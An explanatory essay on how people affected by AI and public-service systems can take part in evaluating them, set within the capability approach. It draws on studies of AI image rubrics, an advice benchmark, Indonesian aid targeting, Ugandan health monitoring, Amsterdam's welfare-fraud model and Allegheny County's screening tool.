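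Someone still has to decide which reasons count as a lack of opportunity. Anand and colleagues counted people as able to eat fresh food even if they had no time to prepare it. When they asked what prevented people from moving home, they treated lack of money as an obstacle, but not family responsibilities. If the clinic scored its survey this way, it would probably count both the warehouse worker and the parent as able to attend, because each can afford the bus. Patients should help decide how answers are scored, since the final percentages depend on it.

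Many of the other questions use functionings or past events as stand-ins for capabilities. For example, people report how often they use their imagination and whether anyone has assaulted them. To test the survey, Anand and colleagues checked which answers were associated with life satisfaction. In their simplified model, 17 indicators from many areas of life had a statistically significant association. This is some evidence that the survey covers things people care about, but it is an odd test for the capability approach, whose supporters distrust satisfaction as a measure of how well someone's life is going.

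Al-Janabi adapted ICECAP-A, a questionnaire that covers five areas of life: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. For each area, people reported both what they were able to do (their capabilities) and what they actually did (their functionings). The 943 respondents were relatives of people who had had meningitis. Among those who answered every question, 34% said they could do more than they did in at least one area. The two answers were identical in 86% of all pairs. In another 2%, people reported doing more than they were able to, which is impossible.

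So a survey of functionings alone would miss part of what people can do, at least by their own account. However, Al-Janabi did not ask why people did less than they could. Some may have preferred a quiet life, and others may have faced obstacles. People in poor health reported more differences, perhaps because they remembered what they could do before they became ill and still thought they could do it.

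The clinic could reduce this confusion by asking patients about one recent appointment. It could ask whether they came, whether they could have come given their working hours, transport and family responsibilities that week, and what they gave up, or would have had to give up, to attend.

Affected people have sometimes helped write general capability questionnaires. According to *Measuring What Matters*, an article on well-being in endometriosis, the developers of ICECAP worked with groups of the people it was meant for, whereas experts chose the topics for another instrument, OxCap. In a project to revise Anand and colleagues' survey for public health, members of the public discussed the questions in five focus groups (Glasgow Centre for Population Health [GCPH], 2008).

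A standard questionnaire would let the clinic compare its patients with other people. But it cannot replace the panel's own questions, because no one could tell from a low score for "autonomy" that the cars have the health service's name on the doors.

### When the total rises and the worse-off group loses

Suppose the clinic asked all 1,000 patients, before the launch and again six months later, whether they could attend without losing pay or leaving someone without care. 800 of them have flexible hours and 200 work shifts.

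| Group | Able to attend before | Able to attend after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 patients with flexible hours | 480 (60%) | 560 (70%) | +80 |
| 200 shift workers | 100 (50%) | 70 (35%) | −30 |
| All 1,000 patients | 580 (58%) | 630 (63%) | +50 |

The health service could truthfully announce that 50 more patients can now attend. But the shift workers, who were already worse off, have lost ground, and the gap between the groups has grown from 10 percentage points to 35. Perhaps the clinic moved its earliest appointments to mid-morning, when more cars were free, and some shift workers who used to come before work no longer could.

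An evaluator who asked only how many patients could attend would miss the loss. Splitting the results by sex might not help either. If a fifth of the men and a fifth of the women work shifts, and the pattern within each sex is the same, the figure for both rises from 58% to 63%. Four other questions would reveal more:

- **Can you choose when you work?** This separates the two groups. The patient database has no record of working hours, so someone who knows about lost wages has to suggest asking.
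- **Could you attend without losing pay or leaving someone without care?** Patients have to answer this both before and after the launch, or the fall from 50% to 35% will not show up.
- **Is there anything you could do before the rides began that you can't do now?** The net loss of 30 might consist of 45 shift workers who lost the ability to attend and 15 who gained it.
- **What changed?** The answers could lead the evaluators to the missing early appointments.

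A small survey could also miss the loss. About 20 people in a random sample of 100 patients would be shift workers, so a fall from 50% to 35% would mean a fall from ten people to seven. If the clinic drew a new sample each time, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it tends to vary by chance, would be

√(0.5 × 0.5/20 + 0.35 × 0.65/20) ≈ 0.15.

That is as large as the fall itself, so the evaluators could not tell whether the fall was due to chance. They should try to reach all 200 shift workers, even if they survey only a sample of the other patients.

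The figures also don't establish that the ride system caused the loss, because the warehouse might have changed its shifts. Comparing the clinic with a similar one that doesn't use the system would help. If the share of shift workers who could attend the other clinic fell by 5 points over the same period, the system probably accounts for about 10 of the 15 points. Patients can also help identify the cause. A warehouse worker might say that his shifts hadn't changed but the 7:30 appointment was no longer available.

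The panel and the health service then have to decide what to do. Bondi and colleagues want a project to make capabilities more equal as well as greater, and this one has made them less equal. A manager could still argue that the system should continue because 80 gains outweigh 30 losses, so it would be best to settle this before anyone sees the results. If the panel and the service had agreed to pause the system whenever a listed group lost more than 5 points, managers could not now decide that a loss of 15 was tolerable. Restoring the early appointments might be a simple remedy, and the clinic could check whether the other patients kept most of their gains.

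### Rubrics for AI images

Twelve patients can discuss one clinic's results in an evening, but they can't check thousands of outputs each time a company releases a new model. Developers often have another AI model check them against a list of criteria called a rubric. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether affected people could supply the criteria.

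The researchers worked with ten blind and low-vision people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group considered two objects from its own culture, such as a guide cane or a traditional racing boat. In hour-long online workshops, participants looked at AI-generated images and real photographs or heard descriptions of them. They said which ones could represent the object to the public and why, then listed what mattered most. The researchers turned these comments into rubrics of about five to ten yes-or-no criteria, and an image counted as culturally appropriate only if it met all of them. A guide cane, for example, had to have a tip at the bottom and could not look like a wooden walking stick.

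For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write its own rubrics. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, was quite similar to the participants'. But its rubric for the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille, required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person.

Participants also said how they wanted to be represented. Notetakers can have a standard or a braille keyboard, so pictures of either are accurate. Blind participants preferred pictures with braille keyboards because these emphasise tactile culture and fit their campaign for more public money for accessible technology. A better-informed model might predict this preference, but it would have no authority to decide how blind people should present themselves.

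When Johnson and colleagues applied the rubrics by hand, the results matched the participants' majority judgement for over 80% of the workshop images. They acknowledge that this is a weak test, because they had used the same judgements to write the rubrics. Participants had also disagreed on a third of the images.

The researchers then tried to automate the scoring. They generated 50 new images of each object with five image models. GPT-4o and a researcher who had led the relevant workshops each checked every image against the rubric. They agreed on 78% to 88% of the images, depending on the object. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because most of the images were bad, so a model that rejected every image would often have agreed with the researcher too.

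| Object | Images the researcher accepted | GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher | Agreement if GPT-4o had rejected every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

Rejecting every image would have done at least as well as GPT-4o for five of the six objects. GPT-4o also accepted 17% of the boat images, none of which met the rubric. It was good at judging some criteria, such as whether a cane was white (98% agreement), but poor at others that mattered a great deal to participants, such as whether braille was valid (39%). Newer models may well do better, but anyone who automates a community's rubric should still report agreement separately for acceptable and unacceptable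 images, and for each criterion, as Johnson and colleagues did.

Participants influenced the criteria but did not control the evaluation. The researchers chose the objects, wrote the final rubrics and decided how to combine the criteria. They also left out anything participants strongly disagreed about, such as whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape. This simplifies the rubrics but may favour the dominant view within a community. Johnson and colleagues describe their method as consultation, and acknowledge that they can't generalise to a whole community from a small sample of people who were easy to recruit. They also warn that participants may see no improvement in the image models, since a company can measure a problem without fixing it.

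### Testing whether people can act on a model's advice

*HearsayBench*, published in October 2026 by Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, uses conversion factors to test the advice that language models give. It contains 400 messages from fictional people who have rights on paper that they cannot use in practice. In one, a girl watches her twin brother leave for school each morning. She doesn't mention that she lives in Afghanistan, where girls over twelve may not attend secondary school. A model has to work out what is stopping her and suggest something she could actually do.

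Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the answers of 15 models from 1 to 5 on several dimensions, including how well each model had understood the person's situation and whether the person could follow its advice. The researchers call the second dimension "Capability", but it measures the feasibility of the advice. Average scores were about 3.6 for understanding and 2.8 for feasibility. Every model scored lower on feasibility than on understanding, by an average of 24%.

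The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had a gap of 5%, while the four weakest had gaps between 28% and 37%. In one of the extreme failures, models advised a Pakistani child in hereditary debt bondage at a brick kiln to communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness.

More feasible advice was not always safer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on feasibility but 0.09 lower on safety, which covers risks such as arrest, injury or punishment by the person's family. No model averaged more than 3.1 for safety. The models with the best overall scores also had the largest gap between how caring their answers sounded and how safe they were, so users could not treat a sympathetic tone as a sign of good advice.

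HearsayBench is only partly participatory. The researchers wrote all the scenarios themselves, based on reports by the United Nations and human rights organisations. They then recruited 57 people from 37 countries, mainly through international student communities, to check a sample. Each checker read up to four messages set in a region they knew well, and said who they thought was writing and what constrained that person. After that, they saw the intended background and judged whether the message sounded authentic. The checkers correctly recognised the situation in 189 of the 200 messages, and the researchers removed or replaced messages that failed.

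These checks make it less likely that the scenarios rest on outsiders' false assumptions. But someone can know a country without having lived under the constraints a scenario describes. A student from Pakistan, for example, may never have met a child who works at a brick kiln. The people most like those in the scenarios did not choose what to test, define what counts as safe advice or decide what should be done about the results.

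The scoring has weaknesses too. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the answers but was also one of the 15 models tested, so it marked its own. Its scores closely matched those of people from the regions on a subset of answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the researchers had revised the scoring rules over several rounds until agreement was high. GPT-5.5 also gave similar scores on a subset, but it was also being tested. Nobody tried to follow any of the advice. The benchmark also provides little information about personal conversion factors such as disability, which were the main obstacle in only 12 of the 400 scenarios.

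The clinic could use a more participatory version to test the model that answers its phone. Panel members could write messages that hint at an obstacle, such as "Have you got anything before nine?", and judge for themselves whether they could use the replies. If a model's judgements usually matched the panel's, it could score replies from later versions of the phone model, and the panel could keep checking a few by hand.

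### Auditing the design before launch

Surveys and benchmarks find problems in a system that already exists. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, propose an audit that could find some of these problems earlier, in the decisions developers make while building a medical AI tool. The auditors ask which conversion factors people need in order to benefit from the tool, and how its design accounts for them.

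Ratti and Graves illustrate the idea with a widely used US algorithm that estimated patients' health risks from how much they spent on health care. Sicker people tend to spend more, but only if they can get care. In effect, the developers had assumed that everyone had the same access to care, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. The clinic's developers made a similar mistake when they treated a missed appointment as the only sign that someone needed help.

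The audit has four steps:

1. The developers document how they defined the problem, chose the data and built the model.
2. Software searches the documents for passages that mention conversion factors or make assumptions about them, using terms that the auditors have chosen with other experts.
3. Internal auditors, who should be ethicists or social scientists, examine those passages and consider whom the tool might exclude.
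4. The auditors and developers discuss the findings in a workshop and look for ways to change the design.

Ratti and Graves imagine a company that uses health records to choose which people with diabetes will receive free meals. An auditor might notice that the developers assume everyone has a freezer and a microwave. The developers might also leave out records that exist only as poor scans, because these are harder to process. But if the scans come mostly from clinics in poorer areas, the model will have little data on patients there. Test results may also be missing for different reasons. One patient may have had no transport to the clinic, another may have ignored medical advice, and a third may have tested herself carefully at home. If the developers fill all three gaps in the same way, they will lose these differences.

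The clinic could find some problems this way before they harmed anybody. For example, an auditor might notice that the ranking model treats all appointment times as equally convenient for all patients, and ask about shift work. But Ratti and Graves describe a hypothetical audit, so there is no evidence yet of how many such problems auditors would find or how often developers would fix them.

Their proposal also gives affected people no definite role. The auditors judge a tool by its effects on the capabilities in Nussbaum's list, and they discuss the design with its developers. An ethicist might well think of the freezer but is less likely to think of the name painted on a car door. The clinic's panel could add search terms such as "shift", "ramp" and "privacy", and send members to the workshop. It should also be free to publish its objections, because otherwise the company decides who hears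 about an internal audit.

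## What participation has changed in field experiments and public AI projects

The clinic's panel could publish its objections, and the health service might still change nothing. Whether participation is worth the effort depends partly on what it changes, and there are at least four possibilities. It could make decisions more accurate, so that help reaches more of the people who need it. It could also increase trust in the decisions, change who benefits, or enable the people affected to do more of the things they value. One of these can happen without the others. For example, patients might trust the ranking more because a panel approved it, even though the same 100 people still get the rides.

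Some of the best evidence comes from development economics, where researchers have randomly assigned villages to participatory and ordinary versions of the same programme. Random assignment matters because organisations that choose to involve people probably differ in other ways from those that don't. They may, for example, have more money or more considerate managers.

### Choosing who gets aid in Indonesia

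Indonesia's government faced the clinic's problem on a much larger scale. From 2005, it paid about $10 a month to some 19 million households during economic crises, intending to reach the poorest third. The World Bank estimated that 45% of the money went to households that were not poor, while 47% of poor households got nothing. Protests followed, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part in the programme.

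Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, worked with the government to test three ways of choosing recipients in 640 neighbourhoods, which had 54 households on average. Each chosen household got a single payment of about $3, a little more than a labourer earned in a day. The researchers randomly assigned each neighbourhood to one method:

- With the formula, officials recorded 49 facts about every household, such as what its roof was made of and whether it owned a motorbike. A statistical model then predicted how much the household consumed per person. In the survey data used to build the model, these facts explained about half the variation in consumption.
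- With community ranking, residents held a meeting. A facilitator hung a string from wall to wall, with one end for the poorest households and the other for the best off. He held up cards with the names of two households and asked, "Which of these two households is better off?" He then placed every other household on the string in the same way. The poorest got the money, up to a number that the government had fixed in advance and kept from the meeting.
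- With the combination, residents ranked everyone, and officials then used the formula to choose among the households at the poor end.

Beforehand, a separate survey had measured the actual consumption of a sample of households. The researchers counted an error whenever a household below the poverty line, about $2 per person a day, got no payment or a household above it got one.

| Result | Formula | Community ranking | Combination |
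|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Complaints in each neighbourhood's comment box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Cost per neighbourhood, including residents' time | $153 | $110 | $213 |

By the government's measure, community ranking had an error rate three percentage points higher than the formula's, or one or two extra mistakes in a neighbourhood of 54 households. The difference was at the edge of statistical significance, and most of the extra mistakes involved households close to the poverty line. When the researchers simulated a payment of about $10 a month, the formula reduced the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% and community ranking reduced it to 32.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

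The comparison was a little unfair to the formula. A formula can show which neighbourhoods are poorer, whereas a meeting can only rank its own residents, but this information went unused because every neighbourhood had a fixed number of payments. The researchers estimate that using it would have made the formula's error rate six points lower than community ranking's.

The effect on trust was much larger. Under the formula, 57% of neighbourhood heads thought the method was appropriate, compared with 94% under community ranking. In one province, 57% of households surveyed said the list had left out someone poor under the formula, and 38% said so under community ranking. Combining the two methods produced as many errors as community ranking, cost the most and left households no more satisfied than the formula did.

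In half the neighbourhoods that held meetings, only a few local leaders could attend, but residents there were as satisfied with the programme as those in neighbourhoods where everyone was invited. They may have liked knowing that someone local had decided, or they may have agreed with the list. This is some evidence against the idea that people care mainly about taking part themselves, although the researchers asked about satisfaction with the programme, not about having a say.

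People in the trial also made more mistakes as the meetings went on. Ranking dozens of neighbours took 1.7 hours on average, and the facilitators had shuffled the cards so that the researchers could test for this effect. The error rate was five to ten percentage points lower for the first household than for those in the second half of the meeting. The clinic's panel would therefore probably judge 20 difficult cases better than 100 routine ones.

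### What the villagers meant by poverty

The meetings made more errors than the formula by the government's standard, yet people preferred the lists they produced. Alatas and colleagues conclude that the main reason was that villagers had a different idea of poverty from the government's. They can't rule out some gaps in villagers' knowledge of their neighbours' consumption, but households that came up early in a meeting were ranked at least as accurately as under the formula. Villagers' private rankings of one another also contained information about consumption that the formula didn't capture.

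To find out what this idea was, the researchers had asked eight households in each neighbourhood to rank one another privately and to place themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. They then compared these answers with the final rankings, using a correlation that equals 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Final ranking compared with | Formula | Community ranking | Combination |
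|---|---|---|---|
| Measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| People's ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Among households with the same consumption per person, people at the meetings ranked those headed by widows about 11 percentile points poorer. They ranked larger households as better off, presumably because people who live together can share costs. They also ranked families with ties to local leaders as better off, perhaps because such families could expect help in a bad year.

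This bears on the argument for letting affected people choose which capabilities matter. Consumption is what a household achieves now. A widow may consume as much as her neighbour this month by selling her goats, but be far less able to earn a living next year. The researchers say villagers paid attention to earning ability and vulnerability. They do not use Sen's vocabulary, but both are closer to a person's real opportunities than current spending is. An evaluator who used only the official measure would count some of the villagers' choices as mistakes, though the villagers had a different aim.

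The villagers may still have been wrong, because they may have treated widowhood as a visible sign of low consumption and given it too much weight. In their private rankings, neighbours also placed households with a disabled member about 5 points lower than others with the same consumption, but the public meetings made no such adjustment. The formula ranked these households about 8 points lower, perhaps because they owned less. A woman who uses a wheelchair could therefore do worse in an open discussion than under a formula that nobody asked her about, even if her neighbours privately recognise that she is worse off.

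Aid programs can also use what people know without holding meetings. *Targeting the poor*, a later report by an overlapping team (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues), covers a trial across 600 villages. In some of them, people applied for aid themselves and officials then checked their claims. This reached poorer people than the formula did and cost less to administer.

### When local elites take over

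Governments often worry that a few powerful people will take control of a participatory process and direct the benefits to their friends, which economists call elite capture. The leaders-only meetings in Indonesia offered a good opportunity for this, because the neighbourhood head chose up to seven people to attend, and they ranked everyone else.

Meetings attended only by leaders produced no more errors than the open meetings. In the open meetings, leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to get a payment than under the formula, whatever their income. When only leaders attended, this gap mostly disappeared, but they still did not favour their own families. Holding meetings in the daytime brought in more women but did not change the rankings.

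A single payment of $3 is a small temptation, though, and Alatas and colleagues warn that people might learn to manipulate such a system over time. Evidence from larger programmes is less reassuring. In *Localizing Development* (2013), a World Bank review of several hundred studies, Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao found that people who take part in local projects tend to be richer, better educated and better connected than those who don't, and are more often men. Capture was more common in poor, remote or very unequal places.

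These findings are compatible. Indonesian neighbours ranked everyone in public, in small communities where most people knew who was poor, and the government had already fixed the number of payments. An AI project usually lacks these protections. The clinic's patients do not know one another, few could tell whether a ranking rule suited the panel's members, and a weekly ride to dialysis is worth much more than $3. The health service could test each proposed rule on the panel members and publish how many of them would gain.

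### Two trials of health monitoring in Uganda

People can also participate by monitoring a service that is already running. In 2009 the economists Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson published an influential trial from rural Uganda. Villagers were told how well their local health centre was performing. Villagers and staff then made plans to improve it and met to discuss them. Infants weighed more, fewer young children died and more children were vaccinated.

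J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda* describes this research as two randomised evaluations covering 75 rural dispensaries between 2004 and 2007. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2018), in *Information Improves Provider Behaviour*, reanalysed the data from the 2009 paper. They again found changes in how staff behaved and how much people used the health centres, but qualified some other results.

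Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, tested a larger programme modelled closely on the first. It involved 187 health centres in 16 districts, and the researchers followed 7,288 households. On average, about 100 people came to each community meeting. Some of them later met the staff and agreed on a written list of what each side would do. Facilitators returned every six months to check progress.

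After 20 months, patients' satisfaction and the quality of their treatment had each risen only slightly, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. For example, health centres were about 6 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs. But people did not use the centres more, child deaths did not fall, and the researchers' other measures of health did not improve. If the researchers had only asked patients whether they were satisfied, they might have called the programme a success.

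The villagers did not put more pressure on the staff either, though the programme was supposed to work that way. Fewer than a fifth of households in the participating villages had even heard of the meetings. Those who had heard of them had no power to discipline a nurse who stayed at home, and could not easily tell whether a shortage was her fault or the government's. The small improvements in care seem to have come from the staff's own response to the programme. These improvements were nearly twice as large where local health officials, who do have authority over staff, came to the meetings. The researchers did not assign officials to meetings at random, so those places may have differed in other ways.

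One possible reason for the different results is that Uganda had changed. Around the time of the first trial, 117 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five, compared with 59 by 2014, when the second programme began. Raffler and colleagues compared six settings where researchers had tested similar programmes, and found that the programmes increased the use of health services only in the three with the highest child mortality. In their own trial, child deaths also fell in the areas where they had been most common. A meeting that persuades parents to visit the health centre can save lives when many sick children never see a nurse, but where most already go, children need better treatment, which a meeting is less likely to provide.

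The two Ugandan programmes asked people to monitor a service rather than design one, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. Still, the later trial points to a risk for the clinic, because a patients' panel that can see every wrongly refused ride but cannot make the health service correct any of them would be in much the same position as the villagers.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's caseworkers review every application for welfare and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would choose which applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

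Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted widely. The city's data protection officer, a commission on personal data and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, whose 15 members included people on benefits and their advocates, did not. The council's members first heard about the plan in the autumn of 2021. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member.

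The council got the city to reduce the number of variables in the model and remove some that could cause bias, such as age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The model also screened for serious errors, so it could have found problems in more than 3% of applications, but most of the people it scored would still have done nothing wrong.

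The city went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported the idea, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. They had good reason to be afraid, because a few years earlier the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to pick out suspects.

The city tested Smart Check in two stages, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results. In the first, which had no consequences for applicants, the city ran the model on past applications and experts checked the ones it flagged. The model wrongly flagged about 18% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 14% of those with it. By this measure, which the city had chosen, the model was biased against foreigners.

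A different measure gave the opposite result. Of the Dutch applicants the model flagged, 40% had done nothing to justify an investigation, compared with 33% of the other applicants it flagged. Both measures are reasonable, but when groups differ in how often their applications contain problems, improving a model on one measure can make it worse on another. The city chose to spread wrongful investigations evenly between the groups because these investigations harm people. Someone who has been wrongly investigated is well placed to contribute to that choice, even without knowing how the model works.

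The city then adjusted the training data until the bias against foreigners almost disappeared, and in 2023 it used the model on real applications for about three months. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, an official list of algorithms that public bodies use, an employee checked each of the model's decisions, and the city planned to decide afterwards whether the new method was better for Amsterdam's citizens.

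The model showed new biases and was now more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than foreign ones. It also led to more investigations, which were hardly any more likely to find a problem. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have reduced the number by setting a higher threshold for flagging people, but the reversal of the bias was harder to explain. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

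The council affected the model's variables but not the city's decision to test it. The city stopped the pilot 20 months after the council had asked it to, and for different reasons. If the pilot had met its targets, the city would probably have continued, even though the council's objection would have been just as strong. The measures that Lighthouse Reports describes also leave out much that matters to applicants, such as how many received their money late or gave up on applying.

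The city learned by going ahead that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It had tested them for bias, which few public bodies do, to judge the model. But it could have tested them without building one. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with valuable input on the algorithm's design and use. The council did give valuable input on the variables, but this credit alone does not show that it had wanted the project to end.

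### Families and the Allegheny County screening tool

Objections can disappear from a government's records even when it documents a project thoroughly. Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff respond to hotline calls reporting possible child abuse or neglect. The tool uses records the county already holds to give the family a risk score. Before and after launching it, the county commissioned an ethical review and independent evaluations and published the results. The county has described this process as a model of responsible AI governance.

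In its published FAQ, the county says, "Community engagement has been a priority for the County throughout the project." It mentions six meetings about the tool, including three early ones with "key external stakeholders". Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, compared this account with seven other project documents. According to an evaluation, the people consulted were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents lists families scored by the tool among the participants.

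The documents do record one concern from the community meetings, whether the tool would collect new data about families. The county could answer this easily because the tool used only existing data. A more basic objection is that the tool treats signs of poverty as signs that a parent is dangerous. A family that relies on public services leaves more records than one that can pay for private help. Brown and colleagues had heard this objection in research with affected families, published in 2019, but Pandey and Saxena found no official document that considered it, even to reject it.

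The ethical review instead concentrated on accuracy, stating that it was "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument available. The county's 2024 evaluation considered accuracy and racial disparities. Both matter, but a tool that perfectly predicted which families the authorities would later investigate could still be unfair to poor parents.

Pandey and Saxena call this pattern the "legibility trap". An agency has to show that it consulted people, so it records what fits its forms, such as the number of meetings and comments on data security. A demand not to build the system has no place on the form, so the agency doesn't record it. On this view, better record-keeping will not help much if the agency decides in advance what counts as a useful comment.

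The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Pandey and Saxena studied documents and did not interview anyone who attended the meetings. Parents may have been there without appearing in the records, and it isn't certain that anyone there objected to the use of poverty data. The documents written before 2019 could not have discussed research published later, although the 2024 evaluation could have. The study therefore shows that the objection is missing from the county's written account, but not why.

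People with some authority over individual cases did change the tool's effects. Pandey and Saxena cite an analysis by Cheng and colleagues, who found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the county's investigation rates for Black and white children. Hotline staff reduced the disparity to 9% by considering each family's situation and allowing for the tool's weaknesses. Staff had this influence because they could disagree with the score, a power the families did not have.

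### Laws that make an agency wait for an answer

Pandey and Saxena contrast Allegheny County with two cities where residents organised against police surveillance. In 2017, Detroit's police signed a facial recognition contract without a public hearing or the city council's approval. Residents campaigned against it for years, and at a council meeting in 2020 the activist Tawana Petty argued that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract. One member explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool.

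This answered the question of whether the technology might help solve crimes, but it didn't address Petty's point about who bears the burden. Pandey and Saxena present the exchange as an example of how official records turn a protest into one preference among others. However, their source is a local radio station's report, so the exchange is better evidence of how the council argued than of what the city wrote down.

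In 2021 Detroit passed a law that requires a hearing and a council vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology. But the law has an exception for urgent circumstances, and the police can decide what counts as urgent. Petty said she was "beyond exhausted" and predicted that the police would use the exception repeatedly.

Oakland, California, has stronger rules. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering a Privacy Advisory Commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. The police must also report each year on the technology they use. Pandey and Saxena identify four features that give residents more influence there: the law requires consultation before a decision, the commission is independent of the police, the agency has to justify the technology, and reviews continue after approval.

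Even so, the commission can only make recommendations, and the council may overrule it. Its nine members are volunteers, and it has no full-time staff. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police had failed to hand over documents the commission had asked for. The law gives residents a say at the right time, but they still need the resources to use it. If the clinic adopted a similar rule, it would need to give the panel someone who could obtain the records and explain them.

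### What participants gain for themselves

A project might expand people's capabilities even if it doesn't change a decision. INSPIRE, a European research project, ran seven participatory pilots, none of them AI projects, with people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. The pilots took place in Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Ireland, Poland, Portugal and the United Kingdom. The teams designed the activities with local groups and often used art and play, partly to help people discuss difficult subjects and partly to make them want to come back.

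*Care, Creativity and Connection* (Bussu, Parry and Arya, 2026) reports that participants became more confident and better able to act politically, and that some of the institutions involved learned from them. If so, people gained a capability they could use elsewhere, much as Bondi and colleagues hoped when they called participation a fertile functioning. But INSPIRE evaluated its own pilots, and people who enjoy a project may overestimate how much it changed them. A stronger test would check a year later whether participants were more likely than similar people who had not taken part to have contacted an official or joined a local group.

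The pilots had less influence on policy. Teams in all seven countries struggled to turn what participants said into action, because it often did not fit the kinds of evidence and reports that institutions use. This evidence from outside AI supports Pandey and Saxena's argument. It also suggests a risk in using creative methods, since an official may admire a mural about life on benefits without knowing which rule to change. Someone has to work out with the participants what the mural implies for a particular decision.

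Bussu and colleagues recommend that funders pay for the time organisers spend before and after formal meetings, building trust and following up on what people said. Paying for this time makes participation more expensive than it appeared in the Indonesian trial, where a meeting cost less than a survey because residents had one clear question to answer and the government had promised to accept their ranking. Connected by Data suggests that UK departments start with small projects and give staff career rewards for participation work, since officials otherwise have little reason to spend time on it.

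### Comparing AI systems built with and without participation

Neither Amsterdam nor Allegheny County built a version of its system without consultation for comparison, so nobody can say how much difference the consultation made. Smart Check might have been more biased if the council had not persuaded the city to drop some variables, or it might have been equally poor. The Pittsburgh food donation project made this kind of comparison, but only in a simulation.

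Collective Constitutional AI came closer to a controlled comparison, because its two models differed only in whether the public or the company wrote their principles. But the researchers measured the models' answers to test questions, not whether using them enabled people to do more.

The clinic's system could be properly tested if the software vendor sold it to 40 similar clinics. The vendor could randomly choose 20 to have a paid panel with authority over the ranking rule, while the others used the vendor's standard rule. Before the launch and a year later, researchers would ask patients at every clinic whether they could attend without losing pay or leaving someone without care. They would also record missed appointments, patients' trust in the system and how the results differed between groups such as shift workers and wheelchair users.

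Even this trial could miss a useful effect. Suppose the share of patients who can attend typically varies between clinics by about 10 percentage points (the standard deviation). The standard error of the difference between the two groups of 20 clinics would then be

10 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 3.2 points.

An effect generally has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 9 points here, for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A panel that enabled 5% more patients to attend would be well worth having, but the trial would probably not detect that effect. Adjusting for each clinic's figures before the launch and recruiting more clinics would both help.

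The researchers should also record what each panel asked for and what the clinic did about it. Otherwise, if the panels made no difference, the researchers could not tell whether patients had made poor suggestions or the clinics had ignored good ones.
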